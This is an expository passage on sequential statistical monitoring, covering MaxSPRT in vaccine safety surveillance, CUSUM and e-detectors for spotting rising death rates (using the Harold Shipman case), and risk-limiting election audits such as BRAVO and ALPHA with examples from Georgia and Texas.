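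Xu and colleagues' 2024 article also summarises studies from England and Israel, neither of which found an increased risk. *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration* (Gorenflo, Davis and colleagues, 2023) compared the Pfizer booster with other COVID-19 boosters in people aged 65 and over, and found a stroke risk similar to that of Moderna's bivalent booster. The November signal was therefore probably a false alarm, caused by chance, an unexplained dip in strokes during the comparison interval, or both.

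### The maximised sequential probability ratio test

The Datalink's programme also compared stroke and other outcomes with rates from before the pandemic. For those comparisons the protocol specifies a different method, the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, which did not produce the stroke signal. Samiullah, Buttery and colleagues trace the test to a 2011 paper by Martin Kulldorff and colleagues in *Framework for Implementation of Poisson MaxSPRT Technique with Variations for Vaccine Safety*.

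Wald's wartime test needs a specific alternative, but safety monitors rarely know how dangerous a side effect would be. In MaxSPRT, they use whichever increased risk fits the data best at each look. If they have seen c cases and would have expected u without any effect of the vaccine, the best-fitting risk ratio is c/u, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

LLR = c × ln(c/u) − (c − u),

or 0 if c is no larger than u. Ten cases when four were expected give 3.16, for example, which is a likelihood ratio of about 24.

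This ratio isn't a test martingale, because the alternative changes to suit the data. A bettor would have to choose the size of the bet after seeing the result. Ville's inequality therefore doesn't apply, and the ratio would eventually cross a fixed threshold even if the vaccine were harmless, just as repeated p-values would. The monitors avoid this by setting a limit on surveillance in advance, stated as the number of cases they would expect by then if the vaccine had no effect. They then calculate the threshold that gives a 5% chance of a false signal before that limit.

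For example, suppose a very short surveillance period ends when the expected number of cases reaches one. The threshold for the log-likelihood ratio is then 2.854, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 17. Any case produces a signal if it arrives early enough.

| Case | Signals if it arrives before this many cases were expected | Chance that it gives the first signal, if the vaccine is harmless |
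|---|---|---|
| First | 0.022 | 2.1% |
| Second | 0.195 | 1.3% |
| Third | 0.504 | 0.9% |
| Fourth | 0.903 | 0.7% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0.02% |

The chances in the last column add up to 5%. A longer monitoring period gives more opportunities for a false alarm, so the threshold must be higher. It is about 3.5 for an upper limit of 10 expected cases and about 4.0 for 100, which correspond to likelihood ratios of roughly 32 and 52. If the monitors keep testing beyond the limit, the total chance of a false alarm rises above 5%.

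The calculation also assumes that the expected rate is known. When the historical data contain fewer than five times as many cases as the upper limit, the protocol switches to the conditional MaxSPRT, which allows for uncertainty in that rate.

### When the evidence falls back

Under the protocol, a signal ends the formal test but is not a "stopping rule" for surveillance. Analysts keep updating the data every week, although under the protocol further sequential testing of the same hypothesis would not be appropriate. The CDC's presentations nevertheless reported whether the latest p-value was below 0.01. In April 2023 it was therefore correct both that the test had rejected the null hypothesis in November and that the current data no longer met the criterion for rejecting it.

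Monitors can report both. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* lists the rate ratio and the log-likelihood ratio at the first signal and again at the end of the data. These are three of its results for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after mRNA vaccines:

| Age and dose | Events, rate ratio and LLR at the signal | Events, rate ratio and LLR at the end |
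|---|---|---|
| 18–39, first dose | 11, 6.92, 8.20 | 146, 7.89, 124.16 |
| 12–17, second dose | 12, 6.70, 8.65 | 54, 3.31, 13.22 |
| 18–39, third dose | 11, 5.21, 5.87 | 32, 2.59, 3.99 |

For the second dose in teenagers, the estimated risk halved while the evidence that a risk existed grew stronger, so a falling rate ratio alone does not show that a signal is fading. For the third dose in young adults, both the estimated risk and the evidence fell, with the likelihood ratio dropping from about 350 to about 54. The remaining evidence was still strong, unlike the evidence on stroke in April.

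Reporting both values doesn't settle how much a past peak should count. The question is easiest to answer for an e-process, such as the wealth of someone betting against the null hypothesis. Suppose that wealth rose from 1 to 100 and has since fallen to 2. The current value, 2, is a fair measure of the evidence, but it doesn't reflect the earlier crossing. The *running maximum* stays at 100, which gives an anytime-valid p-value of 0.01. But the running maximum is not an e-process, so a peak of 100 is weaker evidence than a current wealth of 100.

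If the null hypothesis is true, a bettor whose wealth moves in small steps and eventually disappears has a 1/m chance of ever reaching m. Half of such bettors reach 2, and one in a hundred reaches 100. If each reports their peak, capped at 100, the average report is 1 + ln 100, or 5.6, although a fair measure would average at most 1. With a cap of a million, the average is 14.8, and without a cap it is infinite. Choe and Ramdas (2026), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, note that the expected maximum of a test martingale can grow without limit when the null hypothesis is true.

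### Discounting a past peak

An *adjuster*, or lookback calibrator, is a formula that converts a peak into a fair measure of evidence. One of the simplest converts a peak of m to √m − 1, so 100 becomes 9.

A bettor can earn this amount by dividing the starting wealth of 1 among many accounts, making the same bets in all of them, and closing each account when it reaches its own target. The targets are spread out so that a fraction 1/√c of the starting money has a target above c. For example, half has a target above 4 and a tenth above 100. When a single account holding all the money would have grown to 100, this bettor has closed the accounts with targets up to 100, which together contain 9. The other tenth of the starting money is still in play and has grown to 10, for a total of 19. If the single account then falls to 2, the money in play falls to 0.2, but the bettor keeps the 9 in the closed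 accounts.

Each account stops at its own first crossing, so the whole arrangement is still a fair game. At a peak wealth of 100, the bettor gives up 81 for the insurance, which leaves the bettor better off if the evidence later weakens.

The general condition for an adjuster A is that its average over the possible peaks is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Since the chance of a peak of at least m is at most 1/m, Choe and Ramdas write this as

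∫ A(m)/m² dm ≤ 1, with m running from 1 to infinity.

For √m − 1, the integral is 2 − 1 = 1, the largest value allowed, so any adjuster that is larger at some peaks must be smaller at others. The integral is also 1 for half the square root of the peak, which is the correction of Dawid and colleagues, and for Choe and Ramdas's default, (m − 1 − ln m)/(ln m)².

| Peak | √m − 1 | Half the square root | Choe and Ramdas's default |
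|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 50 | 118 |

The tester has to choose the adjuster before seeing the peak, because picking the best of the three afterwards would exaggerate the evidence again, though by much less than reporting the peak itself. With the adjuster √m − 1, a peak must reach 441 to count as 20.

This discount is for someone who looks back at a stream and picks out its highest point. Someone who names a target in advance and stops on reaching it, like the bettor in the proof of Ville's inequality, does not need it. The Datalink's analysts set their threshold before the first booster data arrived, so the November signal's false alarm rate of about 5% needs no adjustment.

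Choe and Ramdas use adjusters for another problem that safety monitors may face. An e-process is guaranteed to average at most 1 under the null hypothesis only if the decision to stop uses no information beyond what went into building it. In one of their examples, the data are random zeros and ones, and an e-process that measures evidence against randomness is built from a summary of them. If the experimenter stops at the first run of five zeros, which can't be seen in the summary, the e-process averages 1.39 even though the null hypothesis is true. Its adjusted peak averages at most 1 however the experimenter decides to stop, because the chance that the e-process ever reaches a given level doesn't depend on when anyone stops looking. This would also protect a safety committee that decides when to stop monitoring partly from reports from other countries.

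## Monitoring a doctor's death rates for a change

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, murdered patients for more than twenty years before police arrested him in 1998. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and judged another 45 probable. It also asked whether statistics could have exposed him sooner.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applies a version of Wald's wartime test to past records of Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, from 1979 to 1997. It also applies the test to records of babies who had heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary, where an inquiry had found serious failings, and of the adult patients of a team of London heart surgeons.

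### When an alarm would have sounded

In 2001 Richard Baker counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or at the practice, and compared the total with the number expected from other local doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that by 1998 the excess among people aged 65 and over was 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of victims of that age the inquiry later confirmed.

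A natural alternative hypothesis is that patients die at twice the expected rate. If deaths occur independently, observing O deaths when E were expected is 2ᴼ × e⁻ᴱ times as probable under this alternative as under the null hypothesis. Each death doubles this likelihood ratio, and each additional expected death divides it by about 2.72.

By the end of 1979, Baker's count for men and women together was 40 deaths, with 25.3 expected. The one-sided p-value was 0.004, but the likelihood ratio was only about 11. By 1984 there had been 105 deaths, with 59.2 expected, and the ratio was about 790,000. Wald's formula gives thresholds of 99, 9,999 and 999,999 for error rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The ratio for women alone passed the highest threshold in 1985.

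Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues found that the alarm about Shipman could have come in 1985 or in 1997, only a year before his arrest, depending on the data source and the death rate used for comparison. For Bristol, the alarm could have come after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. The London surgeons' results did not differ significantly from what was expected.

These dates are hypothetical. Spiegelhalter and Best point out that nobody had data on death rates among individual family doctors' patients. The researchers also knew that Shipman was guilty, whereas a monitoring system would have had to watch all of the 27,000 or more family doctors in England and Wales. With a threshold of 20 for each doctor, up to 1,350 innocent doctors could eventually cross it by chance. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% requires a threshold of 540,000, which Shipman's record had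 passed by 1984.

### Ten good years

Wald's test assumes that one hypothesis is true from the first observation to the last. But a doctor may practise normally for years and then change. The same problem arises with a machine that wears out or a surgeon whose eyesight fails.

Suppose 10 of a doctor's older patients are expected to die each year, and for ten years exactly 10 do. Each of these years lowers the logarithm of the ratio by 3.07, to −30.7 after ten years. Then the death rate doubles, and each year with 20 deaths raises the logarithm by 3.86. If the threshold is a ratio of a million, the alarm comes after twelve such years and 120 extra deaths, because the first eight years only bring the logarithm back to about zero. If the ratio had been 1 when the death rate doubled, the alarm would have come after four years and 40 extra deaths.

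### Page's rule

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum rule*, or CUSUM, which does not let this credit build up. For a coin that may turn from fair to landing heads 60% of the time, it works as follows:

1. Start with a value of 1.
2. After each toss, multiply the value by 1.2 for heads or 0.8 for tails, as in Wald's test.
3. If the value is now below 1, set it back to 1.
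4. Sound the alarm when the value first reaches the threshold.

This table compares Wald's ratio with Page's value over eight tosses.

| | T | T | H | H | T | H | H | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's ratio | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| Page's value | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 1.99 |

Page's value is Wald's ratio divided by its lowest level so far, including its starting value of 1. After the eighth toss that is 1.27/0.64, or 1.99, which is also the likelihood ratio for the last six tosses. In effect, the rule finds the moment of change that would best explain the data and measures the evidence from that moment on. The name "cumulative sum" comes from the version with logarithms, which adds scores and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero.

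Page's rule is a series of Wald tests whose lower threshold is the floor of 1. Reaching the floor starts a new test and never leads to a verdict of "fair".

For surgeons, the score also has to allow for how ill each patient was. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, describes the version that Steiner and colleagues proposed. Suppose the alternative hypothesis is that the odds of death have doubled. If a patient had a 5% risk of dying, a death multiplies the value by 2/1.05, or 1.90, and survival multiplies it by 0.95. If the risk was 50%, a death multiplies it by only 1.33 and survival by 0.67. The death of a high-risk patient therefore raises the value less than the death of a low-risk one.

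### Why a false alarm is certain

With a threshold of 21, seventeen heads in a row will set off the alarm from any starting value. A fair coin is certain to produce such a run eventually. The probability of ever crossing the threshold is therefore 1, and no threshold is high enough to bring it down to 5%.

Any rule that reacts reasonably fast has this problem. Suppose a rule has at least an even chance of raising the alarm within m tosses after the change, whatever happened before it. Any sequence of m tosses is at most 1.2ᵐ times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, so a fair coin sets off the alarm within any m tosses with probability at least 0.5/1.2ᵐ. This probability is fixed and positive, and an endless stream contains infinitely many separate stretches of m tosses, so a false alarm is certain eventually. The tests of power one avoided false alarms by requiring more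 and more evidence as the stream went on. A monitor cannot do this if it must react as fast in year thirty as in year one.

The usual guarantee is therefore a long *average run length*, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when no change occurs. Statisticians write the required minimum as γ.

Page's restarts make it easy to find a threshold that guarantees a chosen minimum average number of tosses before a false alarm. The tosses between one start and the next form a cycle. If the coin is fair, each cycle has at most a 1/c chance of reaching the threshold c, by Ville's inequality. A false alarm therefore takes at least c cycles on average, and each cycle contains at least one toss. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 tosses before a false alarm. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection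 in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) credits this general result to the American statistician Gary Lorden.

This threshold is much too high for the coin, because a cycle lasts longer than one toss. With a threshold of 21, a fair coin's cycles average about six tosses, and about one in 160 ends in an alarm, so false alarms are about 1,000 tosses apart on average. With a threshold of 1,000, they would be nearly 60,000 tosses apart.

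The wait for a false alarm averages 1,000 tosses but varies widely, because each cycle is a new attempt with the same small chance of setting off the alarm. About 63% of fair coins would set it off within the first 1,000 tosses, and half within about 700.

### How fast a rule can react

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer *detection delay*, the time from the change to the alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a delay of 60 observations, which lasts two months if the data arrive daily but one second if they arrive sixty times a second.

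The delay depends on the value of the statistic when the change comes. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), Lorden judged a rule by its average delay for the least favourable moment of change and the least favourable data before it. For Page's rule, this worst case is a change that comes when the statistic is at its floor. Moshe Pollak later suggested averaging over the data before the change, which never gives a longer delay than Lorden's measure.

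Lorden proved that when γ is very large, the worst-case delay of any rule is at least about

log γ / I,

where I is the average amount by which one observation after the change raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This is the *information per observation*, which is 0.0201 for the 60% coin, as in Wald's test.

The formula follows from a rough argument. Suppose a rule usually sounds an alarm within m tosses of the change. A typical run of m tosses from the biased coin is about e^(0.0201m) times as probable with that coin as with a fair one. A fair coin therefore produces such a run, and so a false alarm, about once in e^(0.0201m) attempts. For false alarms to come only once in γ tosses, e^(0.0201m) must be roughly γ, so m must be roughly (log γ)/0.0201.

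For one false alarm per 1,000 tosses, the formula gives a delay of 6.91/0.0201, or about 340 tosses. But the formula is an approximation for very large γ, and 1,000 is too small for it to be accurate. Page's rule with a threshold of 21 has a worst-case average delay of only about 110 tosses. The table gives approximate values for longer intervals between false alarms.

| Average tosses between false alarms | Threshold | Worst-case average delay, Page's rule | log γ / 0.0201 |
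|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 110 | 340 |
| 1 million | 17,000 | 440 | 690 |
| 1 billion | 17 million | 790 | 1,030 |

The formula overestimates the delay by about 240 tosses in every row, so its relative error shrinks as γ grows. It accurately predicts that making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds about 340 tosses to the delay. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A coin that changes from 0.5 to 0.55 provides a quarter as much information per toss, so the same thousandfold reduction in false alarms would add about four times as many tosses.

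Lorden also showed that Page's rule attains the bound as γ grows without limit. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, this was the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem. George Moustakides proved in *Optimal stopping times for detecting changes in distributions* (1986) that Page's rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any γ. If the observations are independent and both distributions are known, no other rule with as long an average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. So for the coin, a delay of 110 tosses is about the shortest possible with one false alarm per 1,000 tosses.

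Page's rule takes 110 tosses, while the one-sided test with a threshold of 20 needs about 150 on average for the same biased coin. Page's rule is faster because its floor cancels the effect of any early run of tails. However, it is certain to give a false alarm eventually, whereas the one-sided test has at most a 5% chance of ever giving one.

### When the distributions are unknown

Page's rule requires the exact distributions of the data before and after the change, which monitors rarely know. Lorden's proof contained a more general method, which starts a new one-sided test at every observation and sounds the alarm when any test rejects. *E-detectors*, which Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo introduced in 2022, build on this method with bets in place of likelihood ratios.

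Suppose a new bettor joins at every observation with a wealth of 1 and bets that a change has just happened. If there has been no change, each bettor's expected wealth is at most 1, so the expected total after n observations is at most n. Likewise, at any stopping time, the expected total is at most the expected number of observations so far. An e-detector is any nonnegative running statistic with this last property under every distribution the data might have had before the change.

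Suppose the monitor sounds the alarm when the total reaches c. The total is then at least c, so

c ≤ expected total at the alarm ≤ expected number of observations before the alarm.

A threshold of c therefore guarantees an average run length of at least c. The proof requires only that the bets be fair or unfavourable to the bettors when there is no change, so the observations need not be independent or have a known distribution. Page's value for the coin never exceeds the total wealth of such a group of bettors, so it is also an e-detector.

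For example, suppose a clinic scores each patient's disability from 0 to 1, and knows only that the average has been at most 0.5. A bettor can multiply their wealth by 1 + 0.4 × (score − 0.5) for each patient. If the mean score is at most 0.5, the average multiplier is at most 1, whatever the distribution of scores. If every score is 0 or 1, the multipliers are 0.8 and 1.2, the same as for the coin.

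*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves a version of Lorden's bound for cases where many distributions are possible before the change. The bound measures the information per observation against whichever of them is hardest to distinguish from the new distribution. The paper also gives a detector for bounded data that attains the bound for large γ. If the scores turn into tosses of a 60% coin, the hardest distribution to distinguish from it is the fair coin, so the information is still 0.0201. The leading term of the detection delay is therefore the same for a monitor who knows only that the scores lie between 0 and 1 as for one who knows both coins. The difference at moderate γ may still matter, because the result doesn't cover the smaller terms that made the formula too high by 240 tosses.

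### Watching a thousand doctors

The Shipman inquiry asked Paul Aylin, Nicky Best, Clare Marshall and Alex Bottle of Imperial College London whether deaths in general practice could be monitored routinely. They tested cumulative sum charts on the records of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. After adjustment for patients' ages, death rates still varied more than thirtyfold between doctors, and the data contained little about how ill the patients were. The team therefore widened the range of variation it treated as normal.

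According to *Following Shipman*, the report of the pilot, 33 doctors, including Shipman, crossed a threshold designed for 97% successful detection and a 5% false alarm rate. Spiegelhalter and Best show the charts for a threshold that 12 doctors crossed, again including Shipman. The other 11 had a substantial proportion of patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

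If a doctor looks after several care homes, the expected number of deaths is too low, and the chart will keep rising towards its threshold. The average run length describes chance crossings, so it doesn't cover these alarms. A higher threshold only delays them. The monitor has to find a better expected rate or accept that care homes will explain many alarms.

Chance crossings also accumulate when there are many charts. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how England's health regulator monitored more than 200,000 indicators for excess mortality at once. If each had a false alarm once in 1,000 months on average, the regulator would receive about 200 false alarms a month. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer would leave about one every five months, but real problems would take longer to detect.

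### What to do after the alarm

Suppose the coin changes after 10,000 tosses on average, and the monitor uses the threshold of 21. About ten false alarms will come before the change, so the first alarm has roughly a 91% chance of being false. If the coin changes after 500 tosses on average, that chance is about 33%. The alarm is the same in both cases, and the monitor can't tell from the average run length alone which case applies. Very few doctors murder their patients, so almost every alarm from a system like the Imperial one will have some other cause.

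The usual response to a crossing is to inspect, reset the chart to its floor and continue monitoring. An inspector looks at things the chart leaves out, such as errors in the records, the patients' illnesses, or where they lived. Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* reports the Imperial team's warning that the charts can identify unusual results but not their causes. Spiegelhalter and Best likewise recommend using the charts for screening, then investigating cautiously in several stages.

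Without a reset, a value just above the threshold would tend to set off several more alarms from the same run of data. After a reset, the next alarm takes γ observations on average if the process has not changed, but comes soon if it has, so a quick second alarm is evidence of a change. In the coin example, the second alarm would come after about 110 tosses on average if the coin were biased and about 1,000 if it were fair.

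*Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, used charts of this kind. One line tested for a doubling of the odds of death and another for a halving. The first line returned to zero whenever it fell below zero or reached the threshold of 4.6. The study gives 1% error rates for this threshold, which is correct for Wald's original test. But because this line resets to zero, its chance of ever giving a false alarm grows with the number of patients and can exceed 1%.

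The Imperial group went on to run a national system that applies cumulative sum charts to hospital records and alerts hospitals with high death rates for particular diagnoses or procedures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* raises the possibility that some hospitals watch their own figures and act before an alert reaches them. Their death rates might then begin to fall before the alert, and comparing the months before and after it would underestimate the effect of monitoring.

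The Imperial charts would have drawn attention to Shipman's death rates about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, according to an estimate in a witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined the deaths of babies at an English hospital. The statement adds that the signal would not by itself have shown that he was a murderer. Investigators would have had to rule out the explanation that fitted the other 11 doctors, and then examine how his patients had died.

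## Election audits that stop when the count is confirmed

Officials can find the true winner of an election on paper ballots by counting every ballot by hand. That takes a lot of work, so a *risk-limiting audit* starts with a small random sample and expands it only as needed. The null hypothesis is that the reported winner did not really win. Auditors draw ballots at random, keep a running measure of the evidence against that hypothesis, and stop when it reaches 1 divided by the *risk limit*. If it never does, they count all the ballots, and the hand count replaces the reported result.

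*ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) defines the risk limit as the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. The outcome means who won, not the exact vote totals. A false alarm here is a threshold crossing that confirms the wrong winner.

Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 reported results are wrong and the risk limit is 5%. On average, the audits will correct at least 9.5 of the 10. The audits cannot overturn the 990 correct results, because an audit changes a result only after a full hand count.

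### Six hundred ballots

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) turns Wald's wartime test into an audit. Suppose the voting machines reported that the winner received 55% of the votes cast for the top two candidates. The null hypothesis puts the reported winner's true share at 50%, since a tie is the hardest wrong result to catch. The evidence starts at 1. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies it by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. The auditors skip ballots with no vote for either candidate. With a 5% risk limit, they stop when the evidence reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens in a tied election is at most 5%.

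If the reported share is right, twenty typical ballots contain 11 for the winner and 9 for the loser, which multiply the evidence by about 1.105. Thirty such groups, or 600 ballots, bring it to 20. With a 51% share the multipliers are only 1.02 and 0.98, and a hundred typical ballots multiply the evidence by 1.02. It then takes about 150 groups of a hundred, or 15,000 ballots. Stark's simulations give these averages:

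| Winner's share, reported correctly | Multipliers | Average ballots, 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 and 0.6 | 40 |
| 60% | 1.2 and 0.8 | 149 |
| 55% | 1.1 and 0.9 | 598 |
| 52% | 1.04 and 0.96 | 3,590 |
| 51% | 1.02 and 0.98 | 14,930 |
| 50.5% | 1.01 and 0.99 | 58,266 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the average number of ballots an audit must examine. The number also varies widely from one audit to another. When the winner has 55% of the vote, about one audit in ten needs more than 1,200 ballots and one in a hundred needs more than 2,400.

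The risk of confirming a wrong result is usually well below its limit. If a candidate reported to have won with 55% of the vote really got 48%, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is about one in 200.

The number of ballots an audit needs to check hardly depends on the size of the electorate. Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of California's 13.7 million ballots in 2008, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that an audit with a 10% risk limit could have confirmed the win with about 97 ballots. Across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, the median expected sample for the BRAVO audit method was 307 ballots.

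These figures assume that the auditors update the evidence after every ballot. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2021) point out in *MINERVA* that BRAVO is most efficient when used this way. In practice, officials fetch many ballots at once and often sort the list by precinct to save walking. Lindeman and Stark warn that officials must then check the whole batch before deciding whether to stop. Otherwise, a precinct early in the list that strongly favours the winner could end the audit before anyone looked at the rest.

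### When the reported shares are wrong

BRAVO's bets are based on the reported share, which is almost never exactly right. If the winner won by less than reported, the bets are too large. Suppose the machines reported 70% and the true share is 60%, a 20-point margin. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the evidence by 1.4, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.6. Ten typical ballots contain six for the winner and four for the loser, which multiplies the evidence by 1.4⁶ × 0.6⁴ = 0.976, so it tends to fall. In about one such audit in twelve, the evidence would never reach 20, and the auditors would have to count every ballot.

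A reported share of 60% gives multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the same as for Wald's coin, which has no trend when heads come up about 55% of the time. If the true share is 55%, almost every audit would eventually confirm the result, but some would take millions of draws.

When the winner did better than reported, the bets are too small. With a reported share of 50.5%, the audit would need 302 draws to reach 20 even if every ballot drawn were for the winner.

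As with Wald's test, a badly chosen alternative leads to unnecessary counting, but it does not raise the chance of confirming a wrong result. Lindeman and Stark reduce the extra counting by setting the alternative slightly below the reported share, for example at 59% when the machines reported 60%. They also use a lower threshold, as Wald did, but reaching it only triggers a full hand count.

### What ALPHA and SHANGRLA add

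ALPHA, Stark's version of the test, updates its estimate of the winner's share using the ballots already drawn. It starts with the reported share and gives it the weight of some number of earlier ballots, say 100. Suppose the reported share was 60%, and 110 of the first 200 ballots are for the winner. The new estimate is (60 + 110)/300, or 56.7%, so the next ballot multiplies the evidence by 1.133 if it is for the winner and by 0.867 if it is for the loser. The bet stays fair for the same reason as in Robbins and Siegmund's tests for a coin of unknown bias.

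The ranges for ALPHA in this table come from four settings, which give the reported share the weight of 10, 100, 500 or 1,000 ballots.

| True share | Reported share | BRAVO, average ballots | ALPHA, average ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 598 | 608–822 |
| 55% | 60% | over 10 million in some runs | 737–898 |
| 60% | 70% | over 10 million in some runs | 195–326 |
| 60% | 50.5% | 1,529 | 195–426 |

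ALPHA requires checking slightly more ballots than BRAVO when the reported vote shares are exactly right, and far fewer when they are wrong. An official who has no strong reason to trust the machines' percentages should prefer ALPHA.

ALPHA also lets auditors sample without replacement. BRAVO returns each ballot to the pile before the next draw, so its stream never ends. In a town with 20,000 ballots and a 50.5% share for the reported winner, it would need nearly three times as many draws as there are ballots. Without replacement, the odds change as the pile shrinks. If 1,000 votes were tied and the first 100 included 60 for the reported winner, the remaining 900 would contain only 440, or 48.9%. ALPHA uses that share to set its fair odds. Once a 501st ballot for the reported winner appears, a tie is impossible and the audit ends. In Stark's simulations of the 20,000-ballot town, a without-replacement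 version of Wald's test needed 13,085 ballots on average at a 50.5% share.

SHANGRLA, a framework Stark published in 2020, extends the method to many kinds of contest by scoring every ballot. In an ordinary race, a vote for the reported winner scores 1, a vote for the loser 0 and any other ballot 1/2, so the reported winner really won exactly when the average score is above 1/2. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the vote, a "yes" can score 3/4 and a "no" 0, and the proposal passes exactly when the average is above 1/2. Ranked-choice and proportional elections require several such averages. ALPHA can test them all because it only requires scores to lie between zero and a known maximum.

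With several candidates, the auditors test the winner against each loser and stop only when every test has reached 20. They need no correction for the number of tests. If the reported result is wrong, at least one null hypothesis is true, and the audit can wrongly confirm the result only if the test of that hypothesis reaches 20. By contrast, any one of the vaccine monitors' 76 comparisons could raise a false signal.

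The scores can also measure the machines' mistakes. In a *comparison audit*, people check how the machine read each sampled ballot. Lindeman and Stark give an example with 10,000 ballots, of which the machines recorded 4,000 for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. If the reported winner actually lost, the machines must have misread at least 250 ballots, or 2.5%. The chance of drawing 96 correctly read ballots in a row would then be under 9%, so an audit with a 10% risk limit can stop after 96 ballots without an error. BRAVO would need about 1,400. But a comparison audit only works if the voting system records how it read each ballot and auditors can match each record to its paper ballot, which many systems don't allow.

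### Audits in Georgia and Texas

In November 2020, Georgia's machine count put Joe Biden 0.3% ahead of Donald Trump. At that margin and a 5% risk limit, BRAVO would need about 670,000 ballots on average, or 13% of the total. Stark estimates that a full count becomes cheaper than sampling when the sample would be 5% to 15% of the ballots. According to The Carter Center's *Georgia 2024 General Risk-Limiting Audit* (2025), the state had intended to take a sample, but retrieving the sampled ballots would have been more work than counting them all.

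VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) describes Georgia's full count. Teams in all 159 counties sorted just over 5 million ballots in 41,881 batches between 11 and 19 November. They counted 2,475,141 votes for Biden and 2,462,857 for Trump, which confirmed the winner. The margin of 12,284 votes differed from the machines' margin by about 500 votes, or 0.0099% of the vote.

Georgia now compares whole batches of ballots with the machines' totals for those batches. The method is workable but slow. Its 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) calculated that a newer method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300. *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the latest audit checked 20 contests at a 5% risk limit, using 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots.

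Georgia law requires these audits after any election with statewide or federal contests. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* counted 16 states that conducted them as of July 2026, home to 49% of the country's eligible voters. In November 2026, Texas held its first statewide audit under a 2021 law (The Gilmer Mirror, *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election*, 2026). The audit covered the US Senate race, in which James Talarico beat Ken Paxton by 12 points. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to choose which ballots to draw (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026).

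Some critics objected that the audit examines only a fraction of the ballots. The podcaster Joe Oltmann wrote that "A dice roll is not an audit" and called for a hand count of the whole race. But with a 12-point margin and a 5% risk limit, BRAVO needs only about 415 ballots out of nearly 10 million. The dice roll makes the sample unpredictable, so nobody can tamper with only the ballots that won't be checked. Another critic, the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan, also wanted officials to check voters' citizenship. Neither a risk-limiting audit nor a full hand count can do that.

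### The paper record

The audit compares the reported result with the paper ballots, so it cannot detect a problem with the ballots themselves. If someone has changed the outcome by adding, removing or altering ballots, even a full hand count will confirm the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check first that the ballots have been secure and complete since the vote. Without convincing evidence of this, they write, the audit "might be mere theater".

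Stark goes further and argues that ballots marked by a machine are not a trustworthy record of what voters wanted, because a faulty machine may print the wrong choice and the voter may not notice. The Carter Center found that most of the batches its observers saw in Georgia in 2024 came from early voting on these machines. In Stark's view, the 5% limit for those batches covers errors in counting the printed choices, but not errors in printing them.

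The observers also found gaps in custody. Fulton County divided very large batches among its counting teams without recording which team had which ballots. Paulding County chose to hand-count all its ballots and counted the selected batches before the official audit day, so the observers could not watch that count. The Center judged the audit highly credible overall but thought that such lapses could damage trust in a more contentious election.

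### Why the audit can stop for good

Suppose the evidence reaches 20 at the 600th ballot, and the auditors draw another hundred out of curiosity, which bring it down to 8. In a drug trial, such a fall would matter because doctors use the estimated benefit as well as the verdict. Stopping at the first crossing tends to exaggerate both a drug's benefit and a winner's share of the vote, but nobody uses the audit's estimate of that share. VotingWorks notes that an audit neither confirms nor corrects the exact margin. Stopping the audit only lets the reported result stand, and the 5% limit applies to that decision.

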